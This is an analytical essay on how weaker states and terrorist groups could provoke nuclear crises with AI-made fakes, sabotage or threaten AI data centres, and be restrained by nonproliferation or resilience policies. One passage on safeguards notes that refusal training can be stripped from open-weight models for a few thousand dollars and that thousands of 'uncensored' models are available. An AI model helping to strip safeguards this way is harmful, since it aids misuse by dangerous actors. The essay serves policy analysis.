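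Johnson is mainly concerned with non-state groups, which have no cities to lose. Such groups have already brought India and Pakistan close to war without AI. After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the two countries kept hundreds of thousands of troops facing each other for much of the following year. A group willing to kill can therefore start a crisis without AI, and AI would be more useful for worsening a crisis that had already begun.

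Anyone can make a fake video, so most of the risk from easily made fakes would exist without Russia, Iran or North Korea. These states could add more risk by carrying out intrusions that need a professional hacking force, or by having their intelligence services plant forged documents.

### What officials did with false information

The closest thing to a real case is a phone call made in November 2008. While gunmen were still holding a hotel in Mumbai, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert for about a day. Mukherjee denied making the call when American officials asked him about it. Pakistani officials at first insisted that it had come from an Indian ministry's number, but Pakistani press reports later named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in Pakistan for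 the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl.

If the press reports are right, a prisoner met the first four conditions and part of the fifth with nothing more advanced than a mobile phone. Pakistan raised its alert level but did not attack. A caller today could also copy Mukherjee's voice, and might be able to impersonate him on a video call.

In 2016 the website AWD News claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of Johnson's argument. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious. There is no sign that Pakistan moved any forces.

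Reuters reported in 2018 that AWD News belonged to a disinformation network run from Iran. The network published false stories in bulk, and one happened to reach a minister who believed it. Nothing suggests that the network meant to start a war. On this evidence, a routine influence operation could prompt a nuclear threat without anyone intending it, and language models make such stories much cheaper to produce.

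The best-known wartime deepfake failed. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a Ukrainian television channel's website. He appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukraine's government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect something like this, and Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. No unit is reported to have surrendered because of the fake.

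Fakes were better and far more numerous when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. An altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. A forged Pakistani safety notice fed rumours that Indian strikes had caused a radiation leak at a nuclear site, but the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak. After the ceasefire began, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, relied on a fake image of a British newspaper's front page when he told parliament that the newspaper had praised Pakistan's air force. There is no public evidence that either government made a military decision because of a fake.

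AI-generated videos of ruined Israeli cities and downed American-made jets spread widely during the Iran-Israel war of June 2025. Recorded Future judged that AI very likely sped up Iran's existing propaganda in the larger war of 2026. Both wars are poor tests of whether deception could start a war, because the governments were already fighting and fakes could at most have widened the conflict.

Most of the wartime fakes also came from the two sides or their supporters, not from a third party trying to set them against each other. These cases are better evidence of what officials believe than of how often anyone attempts catalytic escalation.

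Officials can also act on a fake without believing it. In May 2017, hackers planted fake, inflammatory quotations from Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar denied them within hours, but media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept repeating them. Less than two weeks later, both countries cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders to it. American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. Detection software would not stop a leader who already wants a confrontation from using a fake as an excuse.

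### Whether a fake could lead to a nuclear launch

Governments do check who was responsible for an attack. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports, citing an American official, blamed Russia, and Zelensky called it a Russian attack on NATO's collective security. NATO examined radar tracks and other evidence, and said the next day that the missile was probably a stray from Ukraine's air defences. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that AI-powered fakes and false-flag operations have made the nuclear rhetoric of the Ukraine war more dangerous. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in more than four years of war, despite many fakes and nuclear threats.

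NATO could take a day because it did not fear losing its weapons in the meantime. Johnson's three-minute deadline applies when satellites or radars report missiles in flight, not when a video appears online. This leaves a gap in his argument. AI makes it easy to produce deceptions such as faked speech and false news, but officials usually have hours or days to check them. A deception that left only minutes would require forging data inside a military warning system, which is extremely difficult.

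A state could conceivably provoke a war between two others by setting off a false nuclear alarm in one of them. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly made, showed Iranian engineers normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. But that took two very capable states years of work against a single plant. Setting off a false nuclear alarm would require deceiving several kinds of sensor at once, and no such attack is publicly known. Of the three revisionist states, only Russia looks remotely capable of one.

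A cheap fake might still be dangerous if it changed how a leader interpreted an alarm from his own warning system. The system in the earlier example gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and only 9% of its alarms were real in normal times, compared with 91% in a severe crisis. A faked recording of enemy generals could convince a leader that he was in such a crisis. If an alarm then sounded, he would think it 91% likely to be real, when the true figure was still about 9%. However, an instigator could not count on a false alarm at the right moment. If the leader believed the recording for three days, the chance of a false alarm in that time would be only about 3 in 10,000. False alarms would be more likely in a crisis that also confused the sensors.

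A fake is more likely to start a war through conventional forces. It leads one side to raise its alert or move troops, and the other side responds to that movement. Because the movement is real, correcting the fake is no longer enough to end the crisis. Pakistan's alert in 2008 was the first step in this sequence.

### Finding the instigator

Fear of discovery should deter a state more now than in 1960, because investigators have become good at tracing intrusions. In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers planted code that pointed to North Korean hackers. Within about a month, American officials reportedly blamed Russian military intelligence, and security researchers showed that some of the North Korean traces were forged. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020.

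Discovering the deception after a month would be much too late to stop a war. The prospect of discovery would help only if it deterred governments from trying, and it didn't deter Russia from disrupting the Olympics. Russia may have expected little punishment for disrupting a sporting event, so the case doesn't show that it would also risk being caught provoking a nuclear war.

Attribution is also harder if an instigator uses ordinary AI tools. Forged code contains traces of how the attackers built it, and the intrusion leaves traces too. A faked recording from an anonymous account may reveal very little about who made it, particularly if they used an open model on a private machine.

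### Remedies

Authentication is the most obvious response to faked speech. A government can attach a digital signature to its statements, so anyone can check whether a video or order came from it. This would have exposed the Zelensky fake even without his reply. But it wouldn't help with Johnson's recording of generals plotting a first strike. Nobody expects a leaked conversation to carry an official signature, so the lack of one wouldn't show that the recording was fake.

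Hotlines help more with leaks, because the victim can ask the other side about them. The chiefs of military operations in India and Pakistan used theirs to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. A direct line would also have been a quick way to check the 2008 call. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, suggested that after an accident or third-party mischief, one side could tell the other that it knew what had happened and ask it "to sit still until the dust settles".

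An enemy that was about to attack would say the same thing, so Schelling wanted evidence as well as words. He proposed keeping observers on standby, whom a government could invite to check that it was not preparing a strike. He also expected that ending an alert would be hard, since neither side would want to stand down first. He wanted the two governments to be able to negotiate a simultaneous stand-down quickly during the emergency, and to consider beforehand what schedule both could accept.

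Messages can also fail to arrive. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the operators. In April 2023 North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls on the hotlines between them.

Giving leaders more time to decide is the most general remedy, because it works against any kind of deception. Schelling argued that wars are caused by decisions rather than accidents, and that leaders decide hastily when they fear they will lose their weapons if they wait. If a country's forces can survive a surprise attack, it can wait for better evidence, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Kahn similarly predicted that the superpowers would build slow systems "with a lot of stops in them", which would make it much harder for a third party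 to start a war.

Johnson lists ways to gain time, including taking missiles off high alert, storing warheads separately and promising not to use nuclear weapons first. He also mentions proposals to ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but points out that a ban would not stop non-state groups or hackers working for a state. Most of these measures are easier for a country with a large, well-protected arsenal. If North Korea stored its warheads away from its missiles, it might lose both in a first strike.

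North Korea could therefore be more dangerous when it is deceived than when it deceives others. Its 2022 law calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, and the country has few ways to check a false report. Johnson recounts that in 2017 fake phone and social-media alerts told American military personnel to evacuate the Korean Peninsula. North Korea would probably read a real evacuation as a sign of war. American forces could reduce this danger without North Korea's cooperation by publicly denying such messages within minutes and keeping their movements visibly routine until the rumour had passed.

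## Attacks and threats against other countries' AI projects

A state that cannot build frontier AI can still try to damage other countries' projects. It could sabotage a training run or bomb a data centre, or threaten to do so unless it gets something in return.

### Spoilers

The usual name for such an actor, "spoiler", comes from research on civil wars. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, first published in 1997) defines a spoiler as a leader or party that sees an emerging peace as a threat to its power, beliefs or interests and uses violence to wreck it. A spoiler can do enormous damage even if it cannot win. After the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected the result of a 1992 election, about 300,000 people died in the renewed war.

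Stedman says spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed to peace. No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so Russia, Iran and North Korea can be spoilers only in a looser sense. They are too weak to set the terms on which others develop AI, but they might be able to upset whatever balance the United States and China reach.

Stedman's spoilers also differ in what they want. A limited spoiler has fixed demands that others may be able to meet, while a total spoiler wants all the power and will not compromise. A greedy spoiler demands more when the risk is low and less when it is high. North Korea looks like a greedy spoiler in its nuclear diplomacy. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors, and it later turned out to be pursuing uranium enrichment as well. If it threatened a data centre to win relief from sanctions,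 granting that relief might stop the threats only briefly. Stedman thinks that a greedy spoiler can join a settlement only if others meet its limited goals and also stop it from adding new ones. In his cases an outside custodian, usually the United Nations, did this, and rival AI powers have no such custodian.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that superpowers will threaten each other's AI projects too, and that this could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works like this:

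1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate all others. If it lost control of the system, that would endanger them too.
2. Its rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait for it to succeed.
3. They could do so, because frontier AI needs huge, visible data centres and fragile supply chains, and most developers have poor security.
4. Knowing this, no government makes an open bid for AI dominance.

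The sabotage would begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's summary of the idea in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes strikes on the energy supply.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Later events have weakened this comparison. Five months after the paper was published, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran for the second time in a year. The war had other causes, but the earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had clearly not produced a stable balance.

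### Whether a weak state could join in

MAIM is a theory about superpowers. A weaker state would have to see a dangerous project, reach it and survive the response. These judgements are inferences from what each state has done elsewhere:

| State | Seeing the project | Reaching it | Surviving the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Partly: its spies have got deep into large technology companies | Yes, by cyberattack, sabotage or missile | Probably, if the response is limited |
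| North Korea | A little, through hackers and remote workers | Suppliers in South Korea more easily than data centres in America | Doubtful after an open attack |
| Iran | Little public evidence | Sites in the Gulf, yes; the American mainland, mainly by cyberattack | Its leaders were already under attack in 2026 |

North Korea's best target might be South Korea's memory chip plants. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and their plants there are within range of North Korean missiles. Destroying those plants could slow AI development everywhere, including in China. But it would almost certainly start a war that Kim Jong Un's regime would lose, so an attack is more plausible as part of a war that has already begun than as a way of stopping AI.

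The word "mutual" also fits these states badly. The United States and China each have AI projects to lose, so each can threaten the other with a proportionate response. North Korea has no frontier data centres, so a threat to deter it would have to be against its leaders, its army or its power stations, which makes it harder to keep an exchange limited.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. If that is right, better security at American developers could make Russia more likely to start such a war, although it would also keep the models out of Russian hands.

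### Criticisms and replies

Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues published some of the main objections in 2025, and Mazarr repeats them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack.

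The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that governments will act against a rival that is building superintelligence, but doubts that sabotage would stop the rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also gives a first-hand account of war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides but never halted either, though the essay acknowledges that the sample is small.

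MIRI also finds a circularity in the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives further reasons why progress is hard to observe. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report it, or happen in a dozen laboratories at once. A rival that stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service might appear to be racing for superintelligence. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it, so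 the monitoring could itself raise tensions.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its own successors. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and respond. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly where the line is, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

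The power grid is a weak example because a blackout is immediately obvious, whereas a company could move gradually from AI-assisted to fully automated research without anyone outside noticing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more persuasively that deterrence need not be perfect. A threat partly succeeds if it makes a rival spend money on protection or avoid its riskiest methods, even if the rival continues its project.

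All this is harder for a state far behind in AI. Russia has capable spies but few people who have trained a frontier model, so it would be worse than China at judging whether a stolen document described a breakthrough or a routine upgrade. It would also have less access to the talks in which the superpowers might explain themselves to each other.

### The argument for striking first

A Russian or North Korean official who wanted to attack an American AI project might argue as follows:

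1. American AI will soon undo our nuclear deterrent.
2. Waiting makes us weaker, because the gap keeps growing.
3. An attack now would stop the project or delay it for long enough.
4. We would survive the response.
5. So we should attack now, or threaten to.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the first premise in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays published by RAND. He argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every missile fired in return. Nobody could test such a strike realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead.

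This objection is good for Russia, which has a large and varied arsenal, but weaker for North Korea, whose few warheads are easier to find and destroy. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. If Fearon is correct but the Kremlin is not convinced, the danger remains. Iran has no nuclear deterrent to lose, so for its leaders the premise would have to be about missiles, air defences or their own safety.

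On the second premise, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. A rival would then have time to adapt, and no single moment would be the last chance to act. States that are behind also keep getting better AI, since open models trail the frontier by months. But a government can grow stronger and still feel that it is losing. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 partly because they correctly expected to fall further behind in ships and oil every month, and the war ruined them.

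MIRI's point that sabotage mostly delays AI projects counts against the third premise. A six-month delay may help China a lot, because it could use the time to catch up, but Russia would still be about as far from building its own frontier model as before.

The fourth premise is the one on which most such attacks should founder. Let *p* be the chance that the AI project would destroy the regime if nobody interfered, *q* the chance that an attack prevents this, and *r* the chance that retaliation destroys the regime instead. If the rulers care only about survival, attacking makes sense when:

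**p > r ÷ [1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)]**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance of working and a 30% chance of bringing fatal retaliation. For attacking to make sense, the rulers would have to be more than 81% sure that the project would otherwise destroy them. If the attack had a 50% chance of working, they would need to be only 46% sure. If the regime were already at war, and attacking a data centre added only a 5% chance of fatal retaliation, even an attack with a 10% chance of working would make sense once they were about 34% sure. Regimes already under attack are therefore the most worrying.

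Threatening an attack is easier than carrying one out, and a government can make the threat without believing any of the premises of the argument for attacking. It only needs to think that its enemy values the target.

### What Iran hit in 2026

Iran provided the first real case on 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli airstrikes began. Amazon said drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a site in Bahrain had damaged equipment there. It reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Banks and payment companies suffered outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere. News organisations reported another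 strike on its Bahrain operations in early April.

Threats against other companies followed. In March the Tasnim news agency, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, listed regional offices and data centres of companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle as possible targets. At the end of the month the Guards threatened 18 companies, most of them American. In early April they said that if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, they would attack Stargate UAE, a very large AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and others. Iran is not known to have hit it.

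These attacks show that a state without frontier AI can hit AI infrastructure with drones that cost a tiny fraction of what they destroy. They are much weaker evidence of whether such a state would go to war to stop superintelligence. The damaged sites were ordinary commercial cloud centres, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model in them. Iranian media justified the attacks by saying that the companies helped the American military. The threat to Stargate was about power plants. Iran treated data centres as valuable American property within range, as it might treat a refinery.

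### What such attacks would change

Attacks on the Gulf's data centres would barely slow frontier AI. The part of Stargate UAE planned for 2026 would draw about 200 megawatts, which could power roughly 110,000 to 150,000 H100s, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster. That is less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Losing it would hurt its owners and might delay one training run, but American developers would still have most of their chips in the United States. They continued to release stronger models after the March attacks.

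The attacks could have more effect on where companies build. Since March 2026, any company planning a data centre in the Gulf has had to consider air defence, insurance and spare capacity in other countries. Mazarr wants the United States to harden, hide and disperse its AI infrastructure anyway, so that nobody expects a first strike to work. Frelinger and Mueller also favour making the AI industry more resilient over trying to restrict the pace of progress (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

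For MAIM to work, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to keep AI projects visible and vulnerable, and to avoid hardening them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A drone attack by a weak state gives a company good reason to hide or fortify its data centres, and a rival superpower may not be able to tell which attacker the company is defending against. Iran could therefore make an understanding between Washington and Beijing harder to monitor without attacking a frontier project. The effect is limited for now, because large clusters are hard to hide.

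Iran's attacks also widened the war directly, by hitting the territory of Gulf states that had not joined the bombing. A covert attack could do worse, because the victim might blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as an advantage of MAIM that it works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since the fear of sabotage is enough to deter. That may hold between two rivals, but with a third state involved, Russia or North Korea could cause an unexplained failure in an American training run and Washington might blame China, which has the most obvious motive. This mistake would be especially easy to make if both superpowers had announced that they would sabotage each other's projects.

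## Treating AI as a nonproliferation problem

Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. For "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, they propose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading. They argue that nobody can predict what such actors will do, so governments should limit what these actors are able to do. They model this policy on the long effort to control enriched uranium.

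The plan makes two assumptions, each only partly right: that North Korea and a terrorist cell pose much the same problem, and that AI has an ingredient governments can secure.

### From "backlash states" to "rogue actors"

In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should contain five "backlash states": Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. He portrayed them as outlaws hostile to the basic values of other nations. "Rogue state" soon became the usual term. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, and the Bush administration revived it the following year.

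The political scientist Robert Litwak objected in a 2000 book that the label "rogue state" had no basis in international law and lumped together countries with little in common. Lake's list included Cuba, which posed little military threat. It left out Syria, which Washington called a sponsor of terrorism but hoped to draw into a peace deal with Israel. Litwak also thought the label made policy rigid, because a president who has called a government an outlaw will struggle to justify negotiating with it. Libya later gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in a deal with the United States and Britain, so at least one of the five countries on Lake's list was open to a bargain. Other critics, including Noam Chomsky, said the United States was a rogue state by the same standard.

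Writers on AI have adopted the term with little argument. Anews' *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states* (2026), which covers a Cambridge University study, uses it in the headline but refers to "hostile states" in the text. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and put pariah states and terrorists in one category. Russia doesn't fit their scheme, because it is not an AI superpower and has too many nuclear warheads, in the thousands, to count as a small pariah.

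### When to restrict AI, and how

Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict only technology that is both offence-dominant, meaning it helps attackers more than defenders, and capable of causing a catastrophe. Software that writes scam emails may help attackers more, but it will not kill thousands of people. Software that finds security flaws could do enormous damage, but it may help defenders more if they can use it first. An AI model that could guide a beginner through making a contagious virus would meet both conditions.

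Their example of who might use such a model is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had a lot of money and some trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. When it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, nobody is known to have fallen ill. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, a mistake a competent adviser might have caught.

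The plan has three levers:

- compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers;
- information security, which means protecting model weights from theft;
- AI security, which means building safeguards into models and the services that run them.

Each control leaves a gap. Someone who can't get restricted chips can still use a hosted model under a false name, and someone who already has a model's weights doesn't need to pass the developer's account checks. Publishing a model's weights makes information security pointless for that model.

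AI security can work well for closed models. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes how a developer can leave hazardous biology out of the training data, train the model to refuse, monitor inputs and outputs, and watch for users who keep asking about pathogens. State-of-the-art refusal training usually takes over a million GPU-hours of searching for weaknesses and training against them, which would cost about $2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Removing the refusals from an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and people can avoid that cost by using one of about 15,000 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face.

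### States compared with terrorists

A state like North Korea is easier to deter than a terrorist group because it has a capital, an army and a ruler who wants to survive, all of which its enemies can threaten. A terrorist group may have nothing to retaliate against. But a state is also much harder to keep from getting something it wants, because it has laboratories, professional hackers and front companies, which most terrorist groups lack.

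The table compares how well particular measures would probably work. The judgements are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Measure | Against a hostile state | Against a terrorist group |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening retaliation | Often works | Mostly fails, unless the group holds territory |
| Blocking large purchases of chips | Keeps it from training a frontier model | Makes little difference, because terrorists use models that others trained |
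| Safeguards and bans on hosted models | Slow down users with false identities and relays | Stop more of them, because fewer have such help |
| Securing weights to RAND's SL3 | Probably too weak against Russia or North Korea | Probably enough |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Weak, because a state laboratory could make its own | Stronger, because most groups would have to buy it |
| Holding back open-weight models | Helps, but a state might steal or distil a closed one | Helps more |

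Terrorists already use AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said it had used leading models since 2023. The models helped the group operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier and study failed attacks. None of these uses came close to causing mass deaths. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect of AI to be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

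Some terrorism researchers are more sceptical. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI are still hypothetical. But chatbots are cheap and easy to use, so that preference is a reason to expect terrorists to adopt them.

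In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) study which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to a major attack. They expect such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that they set the threshold for a major attack at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far below mass death. The NotPetya malware, which did about $10 billion in damage, would have met it if terrorists had released it with the help of AI.

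The threats from states and terrorists overlap. The Houthis, for example, have features of both a state and a terrorist group. Qi Haotian, writing in a Brookings Institution collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, points out that models, data and skilled people move freely between governments, companies and private users. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that more wars among smaller powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, partly because AI capabilities would spread to new groups. The paper stresses that this is very uncertain, especially for biological attacks.

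Still, confusing the two has done damage before. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, key Bush administration officials were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda before September 2001. That autumn, anthrax letters killed five people and greatly influenced the president's war cabinet. Fear that Iraq would give such weapons to terrorists became part of the case for the 2003 invasion. The FBI eventually concluded that the letters came from a scientist at an American army laboratory.

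Treating states and terrorists as one threat also makes it harder to find partners. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of the Brookings essays, Chan proposes that the United States and China adopt common safety guidelines so that terrorists can't switch to the less restrictive country's models. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline for attacks by groups trying to make one country blame the other. Another contributor, Zheng Lefeng, thinks this cooperation is feasible because it would restrain third parties rather than either country's own AI.

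China would have little reason to protect a terrorist cell planning to release a virus. But China is North Korea's treaty ally and a major supplier of technology to Russia, so it is much less likely to hand over evidence about either country's hackers. It might support a nonproliferation agreement aimed at terrorists, but probably not one aimed at "rogue states".

Zheng also explains how nuclear nonproliferation came to restrain terrorists, even though its main treaty is about states. Governments controlled the materials, accepted legal duties to police their own companies and citizens, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. This works only where a government is willing to enforce the rules. In North Korea, the government would be responsible for stopping misuse of AI, but it is also the actor there most capable of misusing it.

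### How far AI resembles uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium. Many of their critics reply that models spread easily. This is true, but it concerns model weights, so chips and weights should be assessed separately.

| Feature | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without an advanced factory | Perfect copies at almost no cost |
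| Civilian use | Mostly fuel for power stations | Nearly all use is civilian | Nearly all use is civilian |
| Amount needed for a fixed purpose | Roughly constant for decades | Falls quickly | One copy |
| Visibility | Enrichment plants are large, though Iran hid two for years | A frontier cluster is hard to hide; five servers are not | An open model fits on one hard disk |
| Suppliers | A few dozen governments coordinate their exports | One company makes most of the best chips | Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish strong models |

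Chips are a better target for supplier controls than nuclear materials, at least for now. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that the most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. They expect this concentration to be temporary because export controls give Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop substitutes. They also argue that large-scale smuggling into China shows that chips are hard to control. However, as far as outsiders know, Russia still has very few chips, so even imperfect controls can greatly restrict a state with less money and fewer suppliers than China.

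Governments can confiscate smuggled uranium, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that nobody can recall open weights after their release. Because weights can be copied, a single failure of control is permanent, whereas a smuggler who wants more chips has to take the same risks again.

**Falling cost.** The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount from which somebody could make a bomb. In Toner's comparison, that amount keeps falling. If it halved every eight months, as the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is said to do, then after five years it would be:

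**25 kg ÷ 2^7.5 ≈ 0.14 kg**

Inspectors would then have to account for uranium by the gram. Chips present the same problem sooner, because running a trained model takes so few chips. If governments could trace 99.9% of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents, the untraced 0.1% would be 20,000 chips, which is only a fifth of a frontier training cluster but enough to run 500 copies of Kimi K3.

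In his Brookings essay, Michael O'Hanlon expects AI and microbiology to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack large, distinctive footprints. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no verification system. Frontier training clusters are an exception because they do have a large, distinctive footprint.

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so strict controls on uranium inconvenience relatively few people. Controls on general-purpose AI would affect far more users, and most companies that sell models want as many customers as possible.

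Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is right for economic and most military uses, but less convincing for pathogens, where an old model could matter much as an old bomb does.

The comparison with uranium holds up fairly well for training frontier models but badly for using them, which is mostly what Russia, Iran and North Korea want to do.

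### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation is infeasible and would make the world more fragile. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. Effective restrictions would therefore have to become harsher every year.

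They claim that even the cost of training a state-of-the-art model is insignificant for a nation state. That is wrong for Russia, Iran and North Korea, which lack the chips to train one. The rest of their argument still holds, because a state that can't train a model can download one.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, thousands of products would depend on those models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the deep access that safety work requires. A society that relied on restriction would also be unprepared if somebody leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

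Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They sort resilience policies into four groups:

1. protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press;
2. building the capacity to respond, for instance through research funding and technical expertise in government;
3. direct defences, including early-warning systems and incentives for defenders to adopt AI;
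4. spreading AI and its regulation among many hands, including through open-weight releases.

They expect the first three to help whatever AI turns out to be like, but concede that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The fourth is also the only one that directly helps Russia, Iran and North Korea, by giving them better models. A government could adopt the first three without the fourth.

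*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same pair, presents the history of software as a better precedent than uranium. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption, wanted built-in access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. It eventually gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

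They also cite automated tools for finding software flaws. Some have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Still, teenagers could take down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

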